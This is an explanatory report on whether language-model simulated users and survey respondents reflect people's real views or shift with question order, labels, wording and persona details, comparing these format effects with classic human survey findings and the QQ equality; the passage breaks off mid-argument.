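# Do Simulated Users Track What People Think or How the Question Is Asked?

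## What simulated users are and how a question's form can shape an answer

A simulated user is a language model that answers questions or holds a conversation in place of a person. Companies that build AI assistants and researchers who run surveys use simulated users for pre-tests, which help them decide what to do with a product before real people see it. Suppose a team has two versions of an assistant's reply to a question about a medicine, one blunt and one cautious. The team writes 1,000 short descriptions of people, has a language model play each of them, and asks which reply they would trust more. When the cautious reply is printed first, 58% choose it. When the team swaps the order without changing the wording of either reply, only 44% choose the cautious one, so the blunt reply wins.

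The order of the options can change a model's answer. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight leading models compare pairs of assistant replies that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, on questions such as which reply felt more trustworthy. When the researchers swapped the order of the replies, even the steadiest models reversed about a quarter of their decisions. Those models were not playing a particular person, but describing a person to the model does not remove the effect. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play 530 real participants in an experiment where each person compared four assistants. An assistant's position swayed the simulated participants' judgements more than the real participants'.

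### Personas and the two kinds of simulated user

A persona is the description that tells the model whom to play, and supplying one is called persona prompting. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that a persona can be a single line (a 62-year-old retired nurse who uses a chatbot about once a week) or the transcript of a two-hour interview. They note that without a persona, a model's answers lean toward the views of younger, better-educated and more liberal respondents, and that researchers add demographic details to counter this. They consider it an open question whether a more detailed persona gives more valid answers.

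Simulated respondents are simulated users that only fill in questionnaires, like the thousand personas in the opening example. An interactive user simulator talks with an AI assistant over several turns, so the model also supplies the topic and the follow-up questions, which gives it more ways to depart from what a person would do. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o in both roles. It wrote each participant's side of the conversations with the four assistants and afterwards judged them.

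Simulated users appeal to researchers partly because they can save money and time. Kirk and colleagues paid their human participants £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, or roughly £5,500 for 530 people, and first had to find people who had joined an earlier study two years before. Kutzner and colleagues say simulation can take a few days where fieldwork takes months, and mention that researchers also use simulated respondents in place of people who are hard to recruit. A researcher can also copy a persona and show each copy a different version of a product, which is impossible with a person. For product testing, *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) describes persona agents that look at screenshots of competing designs and report whether they would engage with each one, with the order of the designs randomised for every persona.

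Teams also have an ethical reason to use simulated users. A team may want to know how its assistant responds to a child or to someone in a mental health crisis. Simulated users let the team run thousands of such conversations without exposing vulnerable people to an untested system.

### What an answer is made of

In the opening example the team wants to measure trust. Trust is the construct, the general name for whatever preference, attitude, trait or behaviour a question is meant to capture. A format effect is a change in answers that comes from order, labels, wording or response scale while the meaning stays the same. The simplest model of a survey answer adds these up:

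*answer = construct + format effect + noise*

Running both orders lets us separate the personas' preference from the effect of position. Let *c* be the percentage of personas that would choose the cautious reply if position had no effect, and *f* the number of percentage points a reply gains from being first. The first run gives *c* + *f* = 58 and the second gives *c* − *f* = 44, so *c* is 51 and *f* is 7. On this reading, the personas hardly favour either reply, and each reply won its run because of position. At least 140 of the 1,000 personas must have switched replies when the order changed.

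Adding personas shrinks the noise but not *f*. The standard error of a percentage near 50 is about 1.6 points with 1,000 independent answers and 0.5 with 10,000, but the seven points stay the same. A large simulated sample run in a single order therefore gives a wrong answer with a narrow margin of error.

Ai and colleagues used a more careful version of the same idea. In their statistical model, each advertisement placement has a strength *v*, and the strength of the reply shown as Version A is multiplied by a factor e^δ. Leaving ties aside, the log odds that A beats B are (ln *v*<sub>A</sub> − ln *v*<sub>B</sub>) + δ. The bracketed term is the construct and δ is the format effect, and the two add as in the simple equation. Both versions assume that a construct exists, with a fixed value, before anyone asks the question. Survey researchers have argued about this assumption for sixty years,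 starting with human respondents, because people's answers also depend on how a question is asked.

### Format effects in people

On 6 and 7 September 1997, the pollster Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought Bill Clinton, then president, was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, discuss the results, partly because such data obey a mathematical regularity, the QQ equality, that later researchers have tested on language models. Clinton was rated honest and trustworthy by 50% of people asked about him first and 57% of those who had just rated Gore. Gore's rating was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came after Clinton. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points when comparing the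 ratings each man got when asked about first, but only 3 points when comparing those each got when asked about second.

The shifts of seven and eight points are each more than twice their standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. The usual explanation is that the first question supplies a comparison for the second, so people who have just thought about one man rate the other closer to him. A pollster who asked only about Clinton first would have found Clinton at 50 and Gore at 60, while one who asked only about Gore first would have found Clinton at 57 and Gore at 68. Gore leads by 10 or 11 points either way, so the order changed both men's ratings but not their ranking.

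Some order effects are much larger. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1948 survey in which 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. The explanation here is a norm of even-handedness, in which people who have claimed a right for their own side feel bound to grant it to the other.

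Wording can matter as much as order. In a 1941 experiment by the researcher Rugg, described by CBS News, 75% of Americans would "not allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 54% would "forbid" them, although the two policies are logically the same. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* traces the gap to the last step of answering, where respondents with similar attitudes translate them differently into the answers on offer. "Yes, forbid" seems to require a stronger view than "no, not allow", so the wording changes the results even though the attitude being measured is the same.

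Research on simulated users often discusses two further effects, acquiescence and the effect of answer order. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a question about whether the United States became more united or more divided after the coronavirus outbreak. Respondents choose between the two in the neutral version, but the leading version asks "Wouldn't you agree" that the country is more united, and more of them can be expected to agree. Answer order can produce primacy, a tendency to choose earlier options, or recency, a tendency to choose later ones. People tend to show primacy when they read the options and recency when they hear them, according to the survey literature reviewed in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model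 Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025).

Option order typically has a small effect on people's answers in telephone surveys. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys, each with two options read out in both orders. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points from coming last. Only 19.2% of the experiments showed significant recency, and 1.8% showed significant primacy. The invented team's cautious reply lost 14 points when it moved from first place to second, an effect more than six times the size of Holbrook's average and in the opposite direction. Telephone polls on politics are a loose comparison for printed replies about medicine, but a gap that wide would still be a warning.

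### Satisficing, or making up one's mind on the spot

Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher and one of Holbrook's co-authors, explains many of these effects by satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough. A careful respondent interprets the question, searches memory, forms a judgement from what they recall and reports it. A satisficing respondent may go through the same steps with less care, looking mainly for reasons to accept an option and stopping at the first acceptable one. Recency effects occur in telephone surveys because hearing the second option interrupts any thinking about the first, and the last option is still in mind when the respondent answers.

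The theory predicts larger effects when the question is hard and when respondents have less skill or motivation. Holbrook and colleagues found much of this, as recency was stronger in questions that were hard to understand, especially among the least educated respondents, and in questions that came late in the interview. But the theory does not cover every effect. Stark and colleagues retested two classic question-order effects on 25,640 people in twelve countries and found that education made no difference to them. The theory also rests on the limited effort and memory of people listening to an interviewer. A language model has the whole question in front of it at once and does not tire during a long interview, so if its answers show the same pattern as people's, the reason is probably different.

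John Zaller and Stanley Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) starts from the finding that when interviewers asked the same people the same political question six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. The political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no real opinion and pick an answer almost at random to be polite. Others, such as Christopher Achen, replied that people do have stable "true attitudes" and that vague survey questions measure them badly. The equation above in effect expresses this second view.

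Zaller and Feldman reject both explanations and propose that most people have conflicting considerations on most issues. On this account, which considerations come to mind depends partly on chance and partly on what the person has recently thought about, and the person's answer is an average of them. One of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Zaller and Feldman's account is that different considerations had come to mind, not that the teacher was guessing or failing to express a settled view. When interviewers asked people to think aloud before answering, about three quarters showed some sign of conflict on each of the three issues in the study. This supports the claim that people have conflicting considerations,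 but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the account. Zaller and Feldman say that a correlation between people's thoughts and their answers does not prove that the thoughts came first.

If they are right about even some questions, those questions have no single number *c* to recover, because an earlier question helps form the preference rather than distorting one that already exists. This probably applies to some questions more than others. The forbid and allow results fit a stable attitude that people express in two ways, while the reporters experiment looks more like people working out what they think. Before a researcher asks, few people have considered which of two chatbot replies they would trust, so that question seems closer to the reporters experiment. Averaging over both orders would still cancel the effect of position, but the result would describe how people answer under those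 two orders rather than a fixed preference that exists apart from any question.

### The standard: move when people move

A model shouldn't fail a test just because its answers change with the question's format, since people's answers change too. Americans in 1997 rated Clinton differently in the two positions, so a simulated user that rated him the same in both would have represented them inaccurately.

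Stable answers can also carry no information about people. For example, a model might always pick option A for the blunt reply and option B for the cautious one, whatever the persona. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, found something close to this after giving a small open-weight model pairs of yes-or-no questions and measuring the probability of each answer. When the model played a survey respondent, it put almost all the probability on one answer for seven of the eight pairs. A human population with the same distribution of answers would be close to unanimous on nearly every question.

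Kutzner and colleagues conclude that a persona fails if it answers more consistently than people do. They want simulated answers to reproduce the direction and approximate size of human context effects. Some of them work for Artificial Societies, a company in the business of simulated populations, which might be expected to prefer a less strict test. The rest of this report judges simulated users by whether their answers shift in the same direction as people's and by about as much. If *h* is the human shift and *s* the simulated one, *s* should be close to *h*, including when *h* is zero. Tjuatja and colleagues give examples of changes for which *h* should be zero, such as adding a few typos or swapping letters inside words.

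The standard requires human data from the population being simulated. Schuman and Presser found in 1974 that Americans were about six points more willing to let someone speak against religion when the question mentioned "the freedom to speak". In *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in eleven countries and found the effect in five: the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands. American personas should therefore react to the added wording, while Danish personas should not. By contrast, the gap between "forbid" and "allow" questions appeared in all 36 replications that Silber and colleagues cite, across ten countries. The interview mode also matters, since people who read the options and people who hear them lean in opposite directions.

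For some purposes, a team that cares about trust can reasonably prefer a simulated user that ignores the order of options to one that copies human weaknesses. Tjuatja and colleagues allow that such a "bias-resistant" simulated user could be useful. But teams often run pre-tests to learn how presentation affects people, such as which warning they heed or which sentence in a consent form puts them off. If the simulated user doesn't react to a change that would affect people, the pre-test will show no effect, as Kutzner and colleagues warn. A model that is insensitive to the order of options can also still react to a typo, so resistance to one format effect doesn't guarantee resistance to others.

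### Estimating a level, ranking options, finding failures

How closely the simulated shift has to match the human one depends on what the team wants to learn. The match matters most when the team wants to estimate a level, such as 51% of users trusting the cautious reply. Any format effect that the design has not cancelled will distort that number, as will any difference between the personas and the real users. The Gallup poll shows that levels are hard to estimate even with people. Clinton's honesty rating was 50% in one version of the poll and 57% in the other, and neither is a truer measure of opinion.

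A ranking of options can stay correct despite a good deal of distortion. An effect that raises both options equally leaves the ranking unchanged, and an effect that favours one position reverses it only when the effect is larger than the real difference between the options. Gore stayed ahead in both orders, but the cautious reply did not, because its true margin of one point over an even split was smaller than the seven-point boost from position. Kirk and colleagues' simulated participants recovered real participants' overall ranking of AI assistants despite their stronger position bias, but their individual judgements agreed with real people's far less well than those people agreed with themselves. A team could have used the simulated results to choose between assistants, but would have been misled if it had used them to personalise the assistant for each user.

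Simulated users can be less realistic when the goal is to find failures. Suppose an interactive user simulator, playing a worried parent, gets the assistant to recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. That one transcript shows a real failure, even if the persona resembles no actual parent, as long as a person could plausibly have written the same messages. A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because simulated users may never raise the subject that would have caused trouble. Kirk and colleagues found that their simulated users discussed different topics from real users and were far more like one another. A list of failures also doesn't show how common they are. A team that reports that 2% of conversations went wrong is again estimating a level, so its simulated users need to do the same things as its real users, about as often.

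## Experiments that change the order, labels or wording of a question

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey to 43 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The US Census Bureau runs this survey every year, and it mostly asks for plain facts, such as a person's sex, whether they have health insurance and whether they gave birth in the past twelve months. Other researchers had begun comparing models' survey answers with those of demographic groups to find out whose opinions a model reflected, and this experiment tested whether the answers could be interpreted that way. The models were given no persona, so the results show how they answer by default and bear only indirectly on simulated users.

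Each prompt listed the possible answers beside the letters A, B and so on. The researchers recorded the probability that the model would reply with each letter and rescaled those probabilities to add up to one. If a model gave A a probability of 0.7 on the question about sex, they treated the model as a population in which 70% of people were the sex listed beside A.

They then measured how evenly each model spread its answers, using normalised entropy. For *k* options with probabilities *p*, this is −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *k*, which equals 1 for an even split and 0 when one answer takes all the probability. A yes-or-no question that divides people 90 to 10 scores 0.47. The scores of real Americans vary widely between questions, since the population divides almost evenly by sex but few people have just given birth. Each model's scores varied much less, which suggested that the content of the question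 had little effect on them.

### The pull of the letter A

To find out what did matter, the researchers reran the questions with the answers in different orders while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. They used every possible order for short lists, up to 5,000 orders for long ones, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. If a model's answers depended only on content, it would choose each letter equally often across all these orders. The researchers called the departure from that figure A-bias:

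*A-bias = P(the model chooses "A") − 1/k*

A model that chooses A with an average probability of 0.80 on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.30, and one that always chooses A has an A-bias of 0.50. All 43 models showed substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in the smaller models, those with a few billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) or fewer. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, showed about as much A-bias as base models, which have only learned to continue text.

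Because A always came first in this test, the models might have favoured either the letter or the position. In another test, the researchers moved the letter A to other places in the list, and the models still favoured it. At least part of the effect therefore comes from the label, whereas the primacy effect in people comes from an answer's position in the list. As a result, GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with too many men when the two answers were in the census's order, and one with too many women when they were reversed.

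Counterbalancing means averaging answers over every order of the options, and survey researchers have long used it with people. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it to remove the effects of order and labels, base models of every size spread their answers almost evenly across the options on every question. For example, a base model gave roughly even odds that a respondent had given birth in the past year.

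After averaging, the answers of instruction-tuned models still differed somewhat between questions, but they had mostly moved away from an even split without moving toward the census. Instruction tuning seemed to bring answers closer to the census only in models above 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

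This also undermines some earlier findings about whose opinions models share. A model whose answers are close to uniform will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Earlier research had found that base models were most aligned with people on lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined the same opinion surveys and found that these were the income, political and religious groups whose answers were closest to an even split.

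### Separating position from content

A small example shows what averaging over orders does. Suppose a simulated respondent answers Yes with probability 0.80 when Yes is the first option and 0.30 when it is the second. The previous section separated preference from position by adding and subtracting percentage points. With probabilities it is usually better to work in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a fixed shift in log odds can never push a probability below 0 or above 1. The two measurements become:

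*content + position = ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39*

*content − position = ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85*

The content part is half the sum of the two right-hand sides, or 0.27, and the position part is half their difference, or 1.12. The content part corresponds to a probability of about 0.57, so the respondent leans slightly toward Yes. Position has a much larger effect, multiplying the odds of Yes by about three when Yes comes first and dividing them by about three when it comes second.

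The plain average of 0.80 and 0.30 is 0.55, close to the 0.57 from the log-odds method, but the two methods can give very different results near the ends of the scale. If the first figure were 0.99, the plain average would be 0.65 and the log-odds method would give 0.87. If the model always answered Yes when Yes came first, the log odds would be infinite and the log-odds method would fail. This is a practical problem with models that put nearly all their probability on one answer, which is called saturation.

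The calculation also assumes that position has an equally large effect in both orders. Two measurements can't test this, because a calculation with two unknowns will always fit two numbers exactly. If the options have letters, swapping the answers while the letters stay in place changes both the position and the letter of each answer. Separating the two effects takes four versions of the question, combining both orders of the answers with both ways of assigning the letters.

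Averaging the two orders removes only the bias that reverses when the order reverses. The 0.57 still includes anything that favours Yes in both orders, which could be a habit of agreeing, a loaded phrase in the question, or a stance the model picked up in training and would give for any persona. An average of 0.50 is just as ambiguous, because it can come from a population of people who disagree with one another or from a model that always picks the first option and ignores the question. The base models in the census experiment were much closer to the second case. Counterbalancing gives a better estimate of what the model answers, but only human data can show whether people would answer the same way.

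### Scale direction, numbers and typing errors

The census experiment used models that are now very old. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five stronger ones: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They took 180 questions with four-point scales from international opinion surveys and varied the direction of the scale (from "very important" to "not at all important", or the reverse) and whether the model replied with a number or the full text of its answer. Again, the models had no persona.

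All five models changed their answers significantly. The researchers put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that the shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. Reversing the scale could therefore change whether GPT-4o's values appear closer to those of Japan or Mexico. This comparison doesn't show that the models are more sensitive to format than people are, since no human group answered both versions. Country averages also tend to differ much less than individuals do, so a shift doesn't have to be very large to exceed 0.114.

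In a second experiment the models judged 600 pairs of cover letters, rewritten so that the letters in each pair expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Ratings shifted significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions when Khan and colleagues varied the assigned role among hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. A real career coach might well judge a letter differently from a real hiring manager, so it seems doubtful that this is a trivial change that should leave the ratings alone, as Khan and colleagues assume. Changing the number of points on the rating scale is a cleaner test, and it produced significant but much smaller shifts on five of the six dimensions.

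Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues found a similar hierarchy when they gave the model a four-point scale with no middle. When they added a midpoint meaning "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. Adding the midpoint arguably changes more than the format, since a person who values all lives equally has no honest answer on the four-point scale. Either way, if a pre-test asks which of two replies a persona trusts more and doesn't offer "neither" as an answer, the team will get a ranking even when the persona has no preference.

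Rupprecht and colleagues tried a wider range of changes. They gave nine instruction-tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values, and altered each question in ten ways. Some changes affected the answer options, such as reversing their order or removing "don't know". Others introduced typing errors, replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased the whole question. They repeated every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews, all without a persona.

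Every model chose an option more often when it moved from first place to last. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold, in Llama 3.1 8B. This preference for the last option is the opposite of the preference for the letter A in the other experiment, and of people's usual tendency to favor the first options in a list they read. The two experiments used different models, labels (letters in one, numbers in the other) and methods of collecting answers, so it is hard to say why the direction changed. The paper is also inconsistent about how it reversed the options. In one place the numbers stay attached to their answers, and in another they are reassigned, so the effects of position and label can't be fully separated. At a minimum, a team can't use the position effect measured in one model and format to correct the results from another.

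Rupprecht and colleagues recommend larger models because their answers were generally steadier. When the answer options were reversed, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same spread of answers on 69% of the questions and Llama 3.3 70B on 50%, while Llama 3.2 1B never did. But Mistral 7B reached 68% with a tenth of the parameters of Llama 3.3 70B, so size is only a rough guide. Longer scales made nearly all the models less steady. For eight of the nine models, the most damaging change was paraphrasing the question and reversing the answer options together, so testing one change at a time can miss how large the combined effect is.

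The results for typing errors are the easiest to judge, because people read past typos, so any consistent shift in a model's answers is an error. Replacing a letter with a random one affected the models more than swapping two letters within a word. The researchers suggest this is because swapped letters are more common and so probably appear more often in the text that models learn from.

### The same changes with a persona

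An early test gave little support to the idea that giving a model a persona might steady its answers by adding information beyond the bare question. Geng, He and Trotta (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, built personas from the sex, birth year and country of real participants in the European Social Survey and had GPT-3.5 say how far each would agree with nine statements. Reversing the scale changed the answers markedly for some statements and little for others. The original order came closer to the real participants' answers on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, but the reversed order came closer on another statement. A researcher could not have worked out from these results which order to use for a new question.

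Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, measured the size of the effect in Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight model. They had it answer 193 World Values Survey questions as ten kinds of people, including Germans, women and conservatives. They either gave the model a persona to represent or fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Reddit posts from forums for each group. For each question, they collected 500 answers, half of them with the answer scale flipped, and converted them all to a common scale from 0 to 1.

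With personas, flipping the scale lowered the average answer from about 0.47 to about 0.26, a shift of about a fifth of the scale's length. The shift was between 0.17 and 0.23 for every group, and between 0.13 and 0.30 in the fine-tuned versions. Changing the persona while keeping the original order moved the average by about 0.06 at most.

That last comparison somewhat overstates the relative size of the order effect. Liberals score higher than conservatives on some questions and lower on others, so the differences between groups partly cancel in an average over the whole survey, while the order effect mostly goes in one direction. Even so, 0.20 is a very large shift. Williams and colleagues think it comes from the underlying model, since it appeared with both methods, and that the model's small size may be the cause. They kept both orders in their main analysis so that the effect would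 cancel.

The order of facts in a persona can also change the answers. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) changed only the order in which the prompt listed the facts about each person. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, 200 personas based on real respondents to a large US election survey, and 100 random orders. Across the 30 policy questions, the gap between the highest and lowest support ranged from 6 to 20 percentage points. On a question about abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, support was 21% in one run and 41% in another.

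Those are the extremes of a hundred runs, and a typical run was much closer to the average, with standard deviations between 1.3 and 4 points. Some of that variation may be ordinary randomness in the model's answers, which would appear even if the order of the facts were fixed. Still, if the personas in tests of two product designs listed their facts in a different order, that could easily produce a difference of three or four points between the designs, and reversing the answer options would not remove it.

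Researchers have not settled on a common practice for ordering answer options. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) keeps the answer options and the facts about each persona in a fixed order, and lists this as a limitation. *Anamnesis* (2026), which describes a platform for simulated surveys, randomises the direction of rating scales because the human survey it imitates did so.

### When the error survives every format

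Asking questions properly may not be enough to make simulated respondents match people. The best evidence for this comes from *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), which tested a much more recent model, GPT-6 Sol. The model played 640 Korean personas and answered eight policy questions from two national surveys, each with about 3,000 human respondents. In the main test, each persona chose between two positions, written as plain statements without letters or numbers and shown in random order. The share choosing a given position differed from the human share by an average of 31 percentage points.

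Since real Koreans had answered a different kind of question, with five to nine options from which they picked a first and second choice, the researchers then gave the personas that original questionnaire. They ran it once with the options in their original order and once with the options shuffled for each persona, and scored the answers as the surveys had scored people's. Seven of the eight questions allow a comparison. The figures are the percentage favouring the first of the two positions:

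| Question | People | Two positions | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 68 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 71 | 76 |
| Climate adaptation before energy transition | 70 | 97 | 50 | 42 |
| Renewables before recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 94 | 95 |
| Flexible work before higher leave pay | 61 | 100 | 89 | 92 |
| Childcare before better teaching | 58 | 79 | 91 | 88 |
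| Tax benefits before cash support | 56 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Average gap from people | – | 29 | 31 | 33 |

Shuffling the options changed the result by at most 8 points on any question and slightly increased the average error. On the full set of eight questions, the two-position test was off by 31 points, and no other format was much more accurate. The error was 32 points with a neutral option, 29 with lettered options in counterbalanced order, and 36 when personas rated each position separately. Five other models, tested in the two-position format, were off by 23 to 31 points.

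Information about the person made more difference than format did. The gap was 41 points with no persona and 30 points when the persona included sex, age, education and region. Adding a full life story did not reduce it further. The personas also failed to reproduce the differences between groups. Where the human surveys showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons, wrong in 51 and tied in 10, which is about as accurate as guessing.

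So the order of the options can't explain why GPT-6 Sol's personas were so far from the Korean public on average. The form of the question still made a difference, though. When personas chose between two positions, only 12% preferred renewable energy technology to recycling technology. Under the original questionnaire, 94% did, while real people were split almost evenly. The error was about 40 points both times but in opposite directions, so the reversal doesn't show up in an average of absolute gaps.

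Going from two positions to a list of eight options changes more than the format, since the extra options give personas other things to choose. But a team planning a survey could reasonably pick either version, and its choice would leave it confident in one conclusion or the opposite one. The usual check, randomising the order of the options, would not have revealed the problem. The two-position test already randomised the order, and shuffling the longer list changed the 94% figure by only one percentage point.

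## Whether models react to question form as people do

Most of the experiments in the last section measured the simulated shift, *s*, but not the human shift, *h*, because no human group answered both versions. Williams and colleagues, for example, could compare their model's large shift only with the general observation that order effects in human surveys are modest.

### Five human biases and three harmless changes

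In 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families on question changes whose effects on people were already known. They took opinion questions from a Pew Research Center panel and built 2,578 pairs, each with an original and a modified version. In 739 pairs, the modification was one of five that change people's answers. Three were adding a leading "Wouldn't you agree", replacing "allow" with "forbid" and reversing the list of answers. The fourth was adding "don't know" to a scale that already had a middle option, which draws some people without a view away from the middle. The fifth was adding or removing the middle option. People who lose a middle option tend to choose the mild answers beside it rather than the extremes.

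The other 1,839 pairs differed only in spelling, with one version containing wrong letters, swapped letters or words whose inner letters were scrambled. These errors should not affect people's answers.

The researchers collected 50 answers to each version of a question without giving the model a persona. They scored each pair of versions by the difference in how many answers were of the kind the bias should make more common. Suppose 30 of 50 answers to the neutral question say the country is more united, and 38 of 50 agree with the leading version. The score is 38 − 30 = 8 answers, or 16 percentage points. They averaged the scores for each bias and tested whether the average differed from zero. A positive average meant that the model's answers had shifted in the same direction as people's do. They scored the misspelled questions the same way, and there the average should have been near zero.

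None of the nine models moved in the same direction as people on all five biases, and all nine reacted significantly to misspellings. Llama 2 70B came closest, matching the human direction on four biases, but it moved 42 points in the opposite direction on "allow" and "forbid". A single success can be misleading, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show. In the full results that Tjuatja and colleagues published with their preprint, leading wording raised the model's agreement by 5.5 points, much as one would expect of people, but the three kinds of misspelling changed it by 12, 19 and 29 points.

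Part of the pattern seems to come from training. Llama 2's chat models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. They reacted less than the base models to leading and "forbid" wordings, which change people's answers, and more to misspellings, which don't. Where a misspelling had a significant effect on both versions of a model, the effect was larger in the chat version in 21 of 27 cases, and 68% larger on average.

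The researchers also measured how closely each model's answers to the original questions matched those of real Americans, and found that a close match didn't predict human-like reactions to the modified questions. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct matched public opinion about equally well but reacted very differently to the modifications. A team that checks its simulated respondents against a published poll therefore learns little about how they will respond to a new wording.

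The experiment can test only the direction of a shift, not its size, because no people answered the modified questions. An average near zero can also hide large shifts that cancel across questions. Some pairs differ in more than the wording being tested. One printed "forbid" pair is about advertisers in one version and employers tracking attendance in the other. The published formula for answer order would not give a positive score to a model that always chose the first option, so the results for that bias are weak evidence. The reactions to misspellings are the firmest findings because they don't depend on the "forbid" pairs or on that formula.

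### Newer models beside human respondents

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares human answers to both versions of each question with those of nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and several open-weight models. All the authors work for Artificial Societies, which sells such simulations and funded the research. The results don't make the product look good, but the company also offers validation and benefits if customers come to expect it.

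For a change in a survey's form, their error measure is the simulated shift minus the human one, or *s* − *h*. They also tested how consistently people and models answered repeated, reworded and related questions:

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a question and its paraphrase | 85% | Llama 4 Scout 90%, the other eight 100% |
| Same answer when a personality item appears twice | 73% | from 54% (Qwen) to 99% (Gemma), with seven above people |
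| Answers on the same side of the scale for opposite statements | 8% | Scout 21%, Qwen 24% |
| Belief in a claim drops at least once as scientific agreement rises | 48% | 0% |
| Fall in the share choosing the first option when the list is reversed | 4.4 points | GPT-5.6 Sol 0.3, Scout 0, Qwen −0.5, Mistral 10.6 |

The paraphrase result is the most striking, but the test made it easy for a model to be consistent. Each of the 64 people answered one yes-or-no question about values and four paraphrases of it. The models had no persona, saw all five versions together and answered them in a single reply. The human figure also combines the format effect with noise, which the equation in the first section separates. People gave the same answer to a duplicated personality item only 73% of the time. Those items had five answer options instead of two, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much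 of people's 15% disagreement across paraphrases could be noise. The safest conclusion is that, on these questions, eight models showed neither the noise nor any reaction to wording.

Scout, playing personas with demographic details, repeated its answer to a duplicated item about 93% of the time, but it answered opposite statements on the same side of the scale nearly three times as often as people did. A respondent who claims to be both talkative and quiet does this, for example. Such answers aren't always contradictory, since people behave differently in different settings, but a habit of agreeing with statements would produce the same pattern. Checking only whether Scout repeated its answers would have missed this. Qwen was less consistent than people on both tests.

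The reversed list comes from a 2024 election study that asked Americans how much attention they pay to politics. GPT-5.6 Sol, Scout and Qwen barely reacted to the reversal, so they missed the human shift by 4 to 5 points. Mistral shifted in the same direction as people but more than twice as far, an error of about 6 points. With 1,630 people split between the two orders, the standard error of the human shift could be as high as 2.5 points, so this one question can't establish how strongly people react to order in general. The models' reactions still differ too much to treat all nine as one kind of respondent.

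### The QQ equality

Pairs of questions allow a stricter comparison, because people's answers to them follow a regularity called the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". Ask half a sample question A and then B, and the other half B and then A. In each half, find the share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other. The equality says that the two shares are the same:

*q = [P<sub>AB</sub>(A yes, B no) + P<sub>AB</sub>(A no, B yes)] − [P<sub>BA</sub>(B yes, A no) + P<sub>BA</sub>(B no, A yes)] = 0*

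The subscripts give the order of the questions. In Gallup's poll about Clinton and Gore, the share of people who trusted just one of the two men was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other, so *q* was only 0.004 in size. Yet asking about Gore first raised both men's ratings by seven or eight points, because more people trusted both men and fewer trusted neither.

Probability theory doesn't require this, since different people answer in each order. But Kang recounts that researchers have found the equality holds closely across 72 datasets, most of them national surveys. Wang and Busemeyer derived it from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement. In their model, answering the first question changes the state of mind from which a person answers the second. The model predicts that *q* is zero without any adjustable parameters, so the equality is a tempting test of whether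 language models answer as people do.

Passing the test can't identify the mechanism, though, because a much simpler one also passes. Suppose a fraction *r* of respondents repeat their first answer, while everyone else answers the second question as if it had come first. The repeaters never give two different answers. Among the rest, the chance of two different answers is the same in either order, so the total is too:

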